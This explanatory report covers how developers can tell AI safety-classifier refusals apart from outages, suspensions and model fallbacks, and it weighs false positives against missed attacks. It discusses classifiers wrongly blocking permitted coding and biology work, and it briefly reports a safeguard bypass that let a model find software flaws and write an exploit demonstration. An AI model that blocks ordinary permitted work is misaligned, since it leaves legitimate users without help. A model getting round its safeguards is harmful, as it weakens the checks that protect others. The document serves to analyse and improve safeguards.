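Users worked out what was wrong by making comparisons. The person who posted *Google message "this site may harm your computer"* (2009) on a technology forum tried a second account on the same computer, then a laptop, and saw the same warnings. Yahoo's search worked normally, which suggested that the fault was Google's. Network engineers also compared what they were seeing. One asked, in the thread that Eubanks (2009) answered in *All Google Search Results*, "Is Google broken, or is the functionality of listing sites as broken, broken?" A reply from Brazil showed that the fault was not confined to one country.

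A third possibility, that the warnings were true, was implausible because attackers would have had to compromise every well-known site at once. Bambenek (2009) also told readers of the SANS Internet Storm Center, in *Google Search Engine's Malware Detection Broken*, that no massive attack on the web was under way.

The false warnings then caused an outage at StopBadware, a Harvard-based project against malicious software. Millions of people went to its website to find out more, and the traffic knocked it offline, according to Softpedia's *Any link returned by search results has been flagged as being harmful*. Computerworld reported that Google's first public explanation made the mistake sound like StopBadware's, before Google took responsibility. Anyone who tried StopBadware's site that morning would have seen an ordinary server failure, with no sign that a bad entry in Google's list had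 caused it.

### A date stops Exchange's mail

Exchange Server is Microsoft's mail software for organisations that run their own servers. According to Microsoft, messages on these servers began to pile up in a queue at 00:01 UTC on 1 January 2022.

The cause was the version number of an update to Exchange's malware scanner. Microsoft numbered these updates by date, so the first one for 2022 was 2201010001. Commercial Integrator, citing another news site, explains that Exchange tried to store this number in a type of variable that can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. The 2021 numbers began with 21 and fit, but the new one was too large, so the scanner crashed and Exchange held the mail it could no longer scan.

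This looked the same as an overly strict filter to people waiting for mail. One administrator who commented on Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) had returned from a holiday to find that nothing had arrived since New Year's Day. Another, replying to ANAND_SUNKA's *Exchange 2016 Antimalwarescanning Antimalware scanning FIPFS issues* (2022), wrote that he had spent a few hours finding the cause and that his mail came back when he switched off the filter.

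Switching off the filter couldn't show which kind of fault had occurred, because mail would have resumed whether the filter had failed or a bad rule had been blocking every message. The server's log was better evidence. It showed that the scanning engine had failed to load because it couldn't convert the number 2201010001. If the filter had been wrongly blocking messages, it would normally have recorded a verdict on each one.

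Microsoft took most of a day to confirm the fault. AskWoody's *Okay Microsoft this is not how to start off 2022* (2022) noted at 10 a.m. Pacific time, 18 hours after the fault began, that Microsoft had still not acknowledged it. Microsoft posted about it shortly before noon. By then administrators had been sharing the workaround, which got the mail moving but left it unscanned.

Microsoft's repair gave the scanner the version number 2112330001, which is small enough to fit but corresponds to a nonexistent date, 33 December 2021. Administrators had to apply the repair on each affected server before the queues could empty. Microsoft also reminded anyone who had switched off the scanner to turn it back on.

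### When the filter itself fails

Engineers have to decide in advance what a system does when its filter can't return a result. A system that "fails closed" holds everything back, as Exchange did, which makes an outage look like a block. One that "fails open" lets everything through unchecked, which can hide the outage altogether.

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model judges whether each proposed action is safe. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, if the second model is overloaded, the user sees a message that it is temporarily unavailable. If the software can't read the second model's reply, the message is "Auto mode could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". A user could easily mistake this error for a judgement on her work. Anthropic advises her to try again because the next attempt usually succeeds. The agent may still carry on with part of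 its job, since reading files and editing them in the working folder don't need the check.

Microsoft chose to let requests through unfiltered when the content filter on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, is down or too slow. The only sign is an error note inside an otherwise normal response. An operator who tracked only the number of blocks would see it fall during such a failure and might conclude that the filter had become more accurate.

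### Refusals that count as successes

Web services attach a three-digit status code to each reply. Codes in the 200s mean the request succeeded, codes in the 400s usually mean something is wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean something is wrong with the server.

When a classifier blocks a request to one of its newer models, Anthropic returns code 200, the code for success. The response's stop reason field is set to "refusal". A second field names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can be null (empty) if the refusal fits no named category. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so software that recognises refusals by their category will miss some.

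Overload and server faults arrive as errors. The table combines the refusal signal with the main codes from Anthropic's *Claude API errors*:

| Signal | What it means | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 200, with the stop reason "refusal" | A classifier declined the request | Use another model, or change the request |
| 400 | The request has a fault, or the customer has reached a spending limit it set itself | Correct the request or the limit |
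| 429 | The customer has reached a usage or spending limit | Wait, or ask for a higher limit |
| 500 | Something unexpected failed at Anthropic | Retry |
| 504 | The request timed out | Retry, or receive the answer in pieces |
| 529 | The service is overloaded | Retry later, or use another model |

Status codes don't perfectly separate blocks from outages. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists "copyright validation" among the checks that return a 400 error, so some judgements about content arrive as errors. A refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. When the server sends an answer in pieces, it sends the 200 code with the first piece, so a server fault can still follow.

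Many companies monitor their suppliers with a graph of errors and an alarm that goes off when errors rise. Anthropic's refusals don't appear on that graph, so the line would stay flat even if a classifier refused half of a company's requests. Overnight batches have the same problem because Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". In its Managed Agents product, a refusal leaves the agent idle, and one of the fields a developer might check can read "end_turn", which suggests that the agent finished normally.

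Automatic retries make outages less visible to users but don't help with refusals. Anthropic's software kit retries a failed request twice by default. If one request in ten fails and failures are independent, all three attempts fail only once in 1,000 times, so most users notice only slower service. Real failures tend to cluster, so retries help less than this suggests. The kit doesn't apply these retries to a refusal, because the request hasn't failed, so the user gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback.

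### Which model answered

When a fallback model takes over, the response includes a marker identifying the model that declined, the model that replaced it and the category of the refusal. Only a classifier's decision triggers Anthropic's built-in fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error instead. The marker is therefore good evidence that a classifier intervened, but not that the block was a mistake.

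A missing marker is much weaker evidence, because later messages can go straight to the weaker fallback model, and those answers don't carry a marker. The developer can identify them in the usage record, which has an entry for the fallback model and none for Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing and warns developers that the system may try Fable 5 again at any time. A conversation could therefore get weaker answers for a while and then better ones, with no change in what the user was asking.

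The model name at the start of a streamed answer can also be wrong for part of that answer. When Fable 5 streams an answer, its name appears in the first chunk. If a classifier stops it partway through, the fallback model continues on the same stream, and only the marker and the final usage record show the change. A program that reads the name only at the start will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

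Fallbacks can also make an answer slower, because the user waits through Fable 5's declined attempt and then for the second model to start. Someone who noticed only the delay would probably suspect a busy server.

If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets Fable 5's original refusal along with the name of a model to try directly. A company that saw its refusals rise on a busy afternoon might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier had become stricter.

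### How other companies signal a block

OpenAI reports blocks on its cybersecurity models as errors, with the code "cyber_policy". Google's Gemini models work like Anthropic's. A moderator wrote in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that a blocked request returns code 200 with the reason inside the response. Microsoft uses both methods, depending on whether its filter stops the question or the answer.

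| Service | How a block arrives | Where the reason appears | Does a graph of all errors include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As a success | Stop reason "refusal" | No |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity models | As an error | Error code "cyber_policy" | Yes |
| Google's Gemini | As a success | Block reason or finish reason | No |
| Microsoft, question blocked | As error 400 | Error code "content_filter" | Yes |
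| Microsoft, answer blocked | As a success | Finish reason "content_filter" | No |

OpenAI's method has the opposite weakness. The block shows up on the graph, but an engineer who looks only at the height of the line may mistake it for an outage and wait for OpenAI to fix it. The wait could be long, because the same code can mean that OpenAI has withdrawn access for seven days.

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks an answer also clears its text, so a program that prints only the text prints "None". The code editor Zed gave users no feedback when Gemini blocked a prompt, because it did not display the reason Gemini supplied each time. Zed's makers corrected this in September 2025 and described the problem in *language_models*, a note on the change.

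Even a reason that reaches the user may be vague. Google's list includes "OTHER", which covers any cause without its own name, and the same entry notes that Gemini doesn't support every language. A user writing in an unsupported language could get the same label as one whose question triggered an unnamed filter.

Mail servers have long used reply codes to separate temporary failures from permanent ones. If a server rejects a message with a code beginning with 4, the failure is temporary, and the sending server keeps the message and tries again, often for several days. If the code begins with 5, the failure is permanent, and the sending server stops trying and notifies the author that the message wasn't delivered. Web codes use the same digits differently, so retrying makes sense after most web errors in the 500s but not after a mail code in the 500s.

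A mail server's reply code indicates whether to try again, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a fault from a deliberate block. A server may return a temporary code because its disk is full or because it uses greylisting, a spam defence that initially rejects unknown senders because many spamming programs never try again. A permanent code can mean that the address is misspelt or that a filter rejected the message. Some servers add a more detailed code, in which a 7 in the middle, as in 5.7.1, indicates a security or policy reason.

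The sender of a quarantined message receives a success code, so they can't tell from the code that the message was blocked. A developer has the same problem when a classifier refuses half of their requests and their error graph stays flat.

### Suspensions and supplier failures

A government order can also interrupt access to a model, even when no filter has triggered and the company's servers are working. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

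The order was still connected with the safeguards. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around them, which turned out to be the technique in Amazon's report. But the suspension applied regardless of what a user asked. A question about giraffes would have failed just like one about hacking, while Anthropic's other models kept working. To a customer testing from outside, this would have looked like the failure of a single model.

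IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copied the entry from Anthropic's status page under the heading "Outage in Claude" and listed it as "minor". The entry's text was a link to Anthropic's statement. The models were unavailable for almost three weeks, so a developer who saw only the label and waited for a fix would have lost far more time than one who followed the link and switched to Opus.

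Switching models didn't protect customers from ordinary faults. For more than half an hour on 16 June, four days into the suspension, about 10% of requests to all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a copy of another status report. Someone who had just moved from Fable to Opus could have had two unrelated interruptions in a week.

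Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. For a time, the model could work through one company but not another. It returned with the new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. The same debugging job, sent to a model of the same name, might have failed in June because of the suspension and in July because of a false positive.

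A supplier's failure can change where a request goes. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several companies. *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (GitHub, 2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 one supplier began returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Copilot automatically rerouted some traffic. GitHub took 36 minutes from its first notice to identify the supplier as the source, and about two and a half hours to close the incident. GitHub didn't say whether the rerouted requests went to a different model or to the same model on other servers.

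OpenAI had rerouted users of the same model in February because of false cybersecurity flags. A programmer who remembered this would have had good reason to blame a filter again in July, but a filter was not the cause that time.

### How to find the cause

These checks run from the most specific evidence to the least specific:

1. Read the status code and the reason field in the original response, not in the message that an app has made from it. A stop reason of "refusal" or an error code of "cyber_policy" settles that a safeguard acted. A 500 or 529 points to a fault or an overload.
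2. Check which model answered, using the final usage record as well as the name at the start. If the software has its own rules for switching models, check those too, because they may respond to overload.
3. Send a plainly harmless control request, such as a question about the months of the year, to the same model in a new conversation.
4. Compare topics, accounts and regions, changing one thing at a time.
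5. Look at the company's status page.

The control request should leave out stored memory, attached files and search results, because Anthropic's filters read these too. If the original request was very long, a second control of the same length on a neutral subject will show whether length is the problem. Even a harmless control can set off a filter, as "hello!" did for one Fable 5 user at launch, so the user should check the reason field here as well.

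One successful control doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. If 10% of requests fail at random, one control will succeed nine times in ten. It takes 29 controls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The fourth check is what the forum user did in 2009 with his second account, his laptop and Yahoo. For an AI model, the patterns point to different causes:

| Pattern | Most likely cause |
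|---|---|
| One topic fails on several accounts, and others work | A filter |
| Every topic fails on one account | A usage limit, a billing problem or a restriction on the account |
| Every topic fails in one region or through one cloud company | A local outage or a rule that applies there |
| Every topic fails on one model everywhere | An outage or a suspension of that model |

Microsoft also describes the reverse of a harmless control prompt: an administrator sends a prompt that should trigger the filter, to confirm that it is running. This is useful for someone who manages a filter on their own service, but risky with OpenAI's cybersecurity models, where suspicious requests count towards a threshold for losing access.

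Anthropic tells Claude Code users to check the status page first after a 500 error, which makes sense because that error already rules out a refusal. For someone who doesn't yet know what kind of failure she has, the status page is the weakest of the five checks, since it covers all customers and its notices often appear late.

If the cause is still unclear, the developer can send Anthropic the request ID that comes with every response. Support staff can use it to look up that particular request, which the outside tests can't do.

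### An example with invented counts

Suppose a company sells a code-checking tool that sends 10,000 requests a day to Fable 5.1, with Opus as the fallback. On Tuesday, customers complain that the tool is down. The counts in this example are invented.

| Result | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 answered | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Fable 5.1 declined and Opus answered | 150 | 660 |
| A later message went straight to Opus | 90 | 450 |
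| The customer got a refusal | 10 | 240 |
| The customer got a server error | 50 | 50 |

The error rate is 0.5% on both days, so the company's alarm doesn't go off. But Fable's classifier declines 900 requests on the second day, up from 160 on the first, and Opus handles 1,110 requests, up from 240.

The engineers look first at the 240 refusals. In 210 of them, the response recommends another model to try directly, which means the system skipped Opus because Opus was overloaded or the company had reached its limit. In the other 30, Opus also refused. Most of the customers who got no answer had therefore run into a capacity problem as well as the filter.

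Next they send 50 harmless control requests, and Fable answers all of them. If Fable were failing one time in ten, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be about 0.5%, so a general fault is unlikely.

The rise in flags could still come from customers sending riskier work. To check, the engineers resend 200 of the requests that Fable answered on Monday. The classifier now flags 14 of them, so it has almost certainly changed. At Monday's overall rate of 1.6%, the engineers would have expected about three flags, and probably fewer, since all 200 requests had already got through once.

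Finally, they read the 14 flagged requests. Eleven are for ordinary debugging, which Anthropic's policy permits, so they are false positives. Three are for code that exploits a flaw, which the policy is meant to block, so the safeguards missed them on Monday. The company can report the 11 to Anthropic, and ask for a higher limit on Opus or name a second fallback model. Waiting for the service to recover, as its customers' complaints suggested, might not have fixed either the false positives or the shortage of fallback capacity.

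The company in this example could also miscount its fallback answers. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers and to raise an alarm if the gap between them grows. On Tuesday, Fable declined 900 requests and Opus answered 660 of them, which leaves a gap of 240. But the 450 later messages have the same entry in the usage record as those 660. If the company counts them too, it gets 1,110 fallback answers against 900 refusals, and the comparison no longer shows the 240 customers who got no answer. It should count only the fallback answers that followed a refusal of the same request.

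### What status pages leave out

Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an entry about a fault on 1 June 2026, is typical. It names the affected products and lists when the company investigated, identified and fixed the fault, a span of 78 minutes, but it doesn't give a cause. OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026) is equally brief about an incident in April. Neither entry would help a user tell whether a safeguard had been involved.

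OpenAI notes that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. Such a figure can hide the complete failure of a little-used model, just as an average false positive rate can hide a high rate in one field.

A faulty filter may not affect a company's reported availability. If the company calculates availability from errors and returns refusals as successful responses, a classifier that suddenly blocked every biology question would leave the figure at 100%. Anthropic and OpenAI may well watch for this internally, but customers couldn't see it on a status page that uses this calculation.

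Status pages can identify the cause of a failure. Microsoft named the filter's rules as the cause in its notices about EX1227432, the mail filter fault of February 2026, although the first notice was slow to appear. GitHub posted its entry more quickly and stated plainly that a supplier was returning errors.

### What an outsider cannot determine

Careful testing can't settle every case, and the hardest is a weaker answer with no notice. The model may have done badly on a hard question, or the company may have swapped it or weakened it, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A user could run a fixed set of tasks at intervals and compare the scores, but small changes take many tasks to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, she would need about 290 tasks before the change and 290 after. She still wouldn't know why the answers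 had become worse.

The model name in a response also comes from the company. It is usually reliable, and the Codex rerouting was discovered through a name in the logs. But users have no independent way to confirm the name, or to see whether the company has changed how it runs a model under the same name.

If the connection drops before any response arrives, there are no fields to read. If the model itself declines in ordinary text, there may be nothing to show whether the cause was its training, an instruction from the app's developer or a misunderstanding of the question.

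Even a clear reason field can't show whether a block was a mistake. If a request passes on Monday and is blocked on Tuesday, the cause could be a faulty classifier or a deliberate policy change, and only the company knows which.

### What AI companies should record and publish

The company could settle most of these cases by logging, for each request, the model the customer asked for, the model that answered, the safeguard that intervened, the classifier version, and whether the system skipped a fallback for lack of capacity. It should also record "the filter flagged this" separately from "the filter was not working". Exchange's log made this distinction clearly enough for administrators to find the fault before Microsoft announced it.

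Customers need only part of this information. When an answer is missing, a field that is never empty could show whether the cause was a safeguard decision, a capacity limit, a fault or an access restriction. Anthropic already comes close to this, but developers have to work out the reason from the status code, stop reason, recommended model and usage record. A single field would be easier to use correctly, and an app like Zed would be less likely to overlook it.

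A company could list its safeguards as a separate component on its status page, with the daily refusal rate for each model and category and the date of each classifier update. A customer who saw there that cybersecurity refusals had tripled after an update on Tuesday would know within a minute why her requests were failing.

The main objection is that attackers read status pages too. Publishing the classifier's score for each request would be a mistake, because attackers could use it to adjust their wording until the score fell. A daily total across millions of requests would help them very little, since it wouldn't show which wording had worked, and they can already see whether their own requests get through. A company could also announce deliberate policy changes on the same page, so that customers don't mistake them for faults.

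## How should false positives be weighed against missed attacks, and what reduces them?

A company that knew exactly how many mistakes its filter made would still have to decide how many to accept. One way to decide is to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake and block a request whenever blocking has a lower expected harm than allowing it.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the filter blocks the request, there is a 1 − p chance that the block is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the filter lets the request through, the expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

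p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a mistaken block costs a user $20 in lost time and a missed attack does $20 million of damage. The filter should then block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 20 / 20,000,020, or about one in a million. A request with a one in 100,000 chance is about ten times over that threshold, so the filter should block it, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 such blocks will be mistakes.

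M should include only the damage that the block would prevent. If other tools would give the attacker nearly the same help, most of the $20 million in damage would happen anyway. If this model accounts for only $20,000 of it, the threshold rises to 20 / 20,020, or about one in a thousand.

F varies too. A good fallback lowers it, and a block that stops a long job raises it. All the costs in this table are invented:

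| Situation | F | M | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, and only this model could help the attacker | $20 | $20 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Good fallback, and only this model could help the attacker | $2 | $20 million | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Refusal, and other tools are nearly as helpful | $20 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Overnight job stopped, and other tools are nearly as helpful | $500 | $20,000 | 1 in 41 |

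Whether the filter should block or pass requests by default depends on how these thresholds compare with the base rate of harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the threshold is one in a million, the filter should block by default and pass a request only if its content is at least 100 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. If the threshold is one in a thousand, it should pass by default and block a request only if its content is at least ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. So a disagreement about how much help attackers can get elsewhere is enough to reverse the filter's default.

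The rule is hard to apply literally, because nobody can measure such small probabilities well. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million requests of some type are harmful, reviewers would have to read about three million and find none harmful. M is also a guess, and it is smaller if an attacker needs fifty answers and must get each one past the filter.

The rule is easier to apply to a change in a filter. Widening a filter is worthwhile if the extra attacks it stops, multiplied by M, outweigh the extra mistaken blocks, multiplied by F. Good average precision doesn't show that this condition is met, because a filter that is right about most of its flags may still flag a group of requests that are almost never harmful.

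### Arguments for a wide margin

The case for a wide safety margin is strongest in biology, where M could be enormous. Anthropic found that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that it could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, the availability of other tools does little to reduce M. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that capable people with harmful aims exist, though not that they send requests to Claude. With a threshold near one in a million, a broad filter would be justified even if very few of them did.

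A large enough estimate of the harm from an attack can justify blocking almost anything. If M, the cost of a missed attack, is $20 billion instead of $20 million, the threshold for blocking when a mistake costs $20 falls to one in a billion, and almost no question about biology would pass. But F, the cost of a false positive, can also be large. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. If blocking a drug researcher costs patients $20,000 in expected benefits, the threshold is about one in a thousand, even with M at $20 million. Biology therefore shouldn't have a single threshold. A question about a blood test has a low F, and so a low threshold, but its chance of contributing to a weapon is below even that.

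Supporters of wide margins can also argue that falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm of each mistaken block. This works well if the weaker model is good enough for honest users but not for attackers. That is plausible for everyday biology, since Opus 5 can explain a lab result and, according to Anthropic, can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. It is less plausible when both models can do the task, because the block then barely hinders either honest users or attackers.

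Anthropic argues that a broad filter let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months. That is a good argument, but it justifies the margin only until a narrower filter is ready. A visible filter may need some margin permanently because, as Anthropic wrote in the statement Willison quoted, people can probe it.

### Arguments against a wide margin

Security defenders lose most from a wide margin in cybersecurity, and their losses can spread to everyone who uses the software they protect. If each blocked defender would have prevented an average of $2,000 of damage by fixing a flaw, and M is $20 million, the threshold rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. When OpenAI launched its trusted access programme in February 2026, it noted that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it, and said that restrictions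 had historically got in the way of good-faith work.

Defenders can still use the fallback model to find many of the easier flaws, and verified defenders can apply for more access. How much that access helps depends on how many defenders can get through the application, and how soon.

Critics also argue that blocking is pointless when comparable help is available elsewhere. OpenAI predicted in the same announcement that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. But a blocked defender can use those models too. If switching cuts her loss from $20 to $5, and M falls to $20,000, the threshold is about one in 4,000. That is still 250 times one in a million, so the critics' argument still holds.

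The availability of other tools is a strong reason to allow routine security work but a weak reason to allow everything, because those tools can't match the most capable models on the hardest tasks. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An attacker couldn't have replaced that help by switching to a weaker model.

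Finally, blocked users may leave. If a $20 interruption makes a customer cancel a subscription, the company loses much more than $20, and the customer may move to a model with weaker safeguards. But attackers also leave when a filter blocks them, and the company can't easily tell the two groups apart. The evidence that mistaken blocks drive honest users away is mostly anecdotal, so this argument deserves less weight than the other two.

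### The retuned classifier of June 2026

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a retuned cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 that stopped a bypass Amazon's researchers had reported but flagged routine coding more often. The change is a good test of these arguments because Anthropic published unusually specific evidence about what an attacker could gain from the bypass.

The bypass had let Fable 5 identify software flaws that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the skills unique to Mythos.

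Suppose the new classifier stops ten attackers a day and wrongly flags 5,000 more coding requests, each at a cost of $2 because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. The extra false positives cost $10,000 a day, so the retuning is worthwhile only if each stopped attacker would otherwise have done at least $1,000 of extra damage. On Anthropic's evidence, the extra damage could be close to zero, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. Opus 4.8's own filters might stop some attackers, but presumably they would have done so before the retuning too.

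In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed scoring any bypass on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The first two mostly determine M, and the other two determine how many people are likely to try. Amazon's bypass would score very low on capability gain, and Anthropic classed it as minor. Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how strongly to respond, but a score this low would hardly justify a classifier that makes everyday programming worse.

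There are two reasons to be less critical. The tests covered the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have worked on harder flaws. However, Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had reached the core harmful behaviour it aims to block. It also reported that government testers had tried both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong".

The more important reason the retuning may have been worthwhile is that Fable 5 was offline. The US government lifted its export controls on the day Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic didn't say whether the retuning was a condition, but if the government would not have lifted the controls without it, the retuning was a good trade for programmers too. It looks like a poor trade if its only benefit was protection against the bypass.

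### Rewriting the rules for biology

Anthropic's August 2026 revision of its biology rules reduced false positives more than any other remedy for which a company has published a figure. Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the rewritten rules, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The revision took several weeks, but users then benefited without having to do anything. It also followed the threshold rule's logic, because questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork are common and have a tiny chance of causing harm, so allowing them removes many mistaken blocks at little risk. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

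Anthropic gives weaker evidence about missed attacks than about false positives. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful content and on dual-use research, but didn't report the miss rate before or after the change. If misses rose from 1% of dangerous requests to 2%, they would have doubled, and with a large enough M that could outweigh the 85%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a company that wants credit for reducing false positives should publish its miss rates too.

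A better model can reduce both false positives and missed attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That result concerns the model's own judgement. Two-stage filtering brings a similar improvement to the filters around the model by checking a suspicious request more closely before blocking it.

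Anthropic has since extended the revised approach to another Claude model. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and passes dual-use research to Opus 5. A toxicologist who upgrades to Opus 5.5 may therefore still get answers from Opus 5, while a student gets them from the new model. The stricter treatment of Opus 5.5 also fits the rule, because M rises with the model's ability. In cybersecurity, both Opus models can search source code for flaws, but penetration testing can still trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8.

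### Trusted access

Rewriting the rules can't help a penetration tester whose requests look exactly like an attacker's, but trusted access can, because it changes the estimate of who is asking. Suppose one in 200 people who ask for a working demonstration of a software flaw is an attacker, and the filter should block requests when that share is above one in 1,000. It should then block this request. If identity checks reduce the share of attackers among verified users to one in 20,000, the filter should allow the same request from a verified user.

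OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to two requests depend on the level of access. The first request is for a working demonstration of a published security flaw, so that a team can check that its fix works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and suggests safer ways to check, while the same model with trusted access writes the demonstration. The second request is to run the demonstration against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, carries it out. Filters still block trusted users from activities such as stealing passwords or deploying malware.

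OpenAI chose these examples, so they show what the programme is for but not how reliably it works. OpenAI says the middle level of access is enough for the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, but gives no figure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many honest applicants it turns away, or how often approved users misuse their access.

By November 2026 OpenAI called the programme Daybreak and had divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check, turn on its strictest account security and register a physical security key. A thief who took over a trusted account would inherit its permissions, so the identity check is a sound basis for filtering only if accounts are hard to steal.

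These conditions exclude many honest people. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. People whose employer manages their account can't turn on the required security setting, so the employer has to apply through a separate process. A 17-year-old who maintains a popular open-source program could have a legitimate use for the model but would have no way to qualify.

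The verification process also produces false positives. If OpenAI denies an application, its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI removed some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in the process and told them, "This was our error", but they still had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A mistaken rejection can affect every security request a defender makes for months, while a mistaken block on one request might delay her by only twenty minutes.

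Approval doesn't necessarily bring access to the best model either. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Terra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users too. Similarly, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers Opus 5 with fewer restrictions to organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through the programme, but doesn't include Opus 5.5. Both companies have good reason to be more careful with a stronger model, but verified defenders may have to wait to do security work with models that ordinary users already use for other work.

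Settings can also undo the benefit. If a developer with Daybreak approval leaves one field out of a request to Terra, she gets the standard safeguards. The answer may look normal, so she might discover the omission only when the filter blocks her. OpenAI's default programming projects aren't eligible, so an owner of the organisation has to enable Daybreak on a separate project.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is the most promising remedy for vaccine researchers whom even a perfectly accurate classifier would block. It does less for retired virologists and independent scientists, because Anthropic verifies organisations rather than individuals.

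### Account trust signals

A company can also adjust its filters using an account's history, without asking the user to apply for anything. Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks on its Opus models. It doesn't list the signals, which makes them harder for attackers to fake but also for honest users to correct.

When an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, OpenAI may run additional safety checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flags can extend them. OpenAI also planned to let activity in Codex affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

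An extra check disrupts users much less than a block, because the answer continues if the check finds it safe. If waiting for the check costs a user ten cents and a missed attack costs $20,000, a perfectly accurate check is worthwhile for any request with more than a one in 200,000 chance of being harmful.

But the history contains false positives. Suppose a security engineer and an ordinary programmer each send 200 harmless requests a week, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the engineer's and 0.01% of the programmer's. If three flags in a week trigger account-level checks, and the flags are independent, the engineer has a 32% chance of triggering them and the programmer has about one chance in 770,000. The system would treat the engineer as riskier because it had wrongly flagged her requests. A company could reduce this problem by discounting flags that a reviewer has found to be wrong,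 or by comparing each user with others who do similar work.

### Appeals and explanations

An appeal can correct a mistake that the filter cannot detect, but usually too late for the request that prompted it. OpenAI says that giving an answer a thumbs-down helps improve its systems but doesn't immediately remove account-level checks. Anthropic also uses reports to narrow its filters.

These reports are more valuable to the company than to the user, because they point to possible mistakes the company might not find by itself, while writing one takes the user's time and mostly benefits future users. Appeals should matter most for suspended accounts and rejected applications, where the loss continues until someone reverses the decision. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn those decisions when the problem is a failed identity check.

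A defender's best proof that a penetration test is legitimate may be a contract naming the client and the systems to test, but OpenAI asks people not to send support staff confidential information about third parties or details of the systems they are targeting. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the reviewer with only a brief, edited description of the job. A form that let the client confirm the work privately would give the reviewer better evidence.

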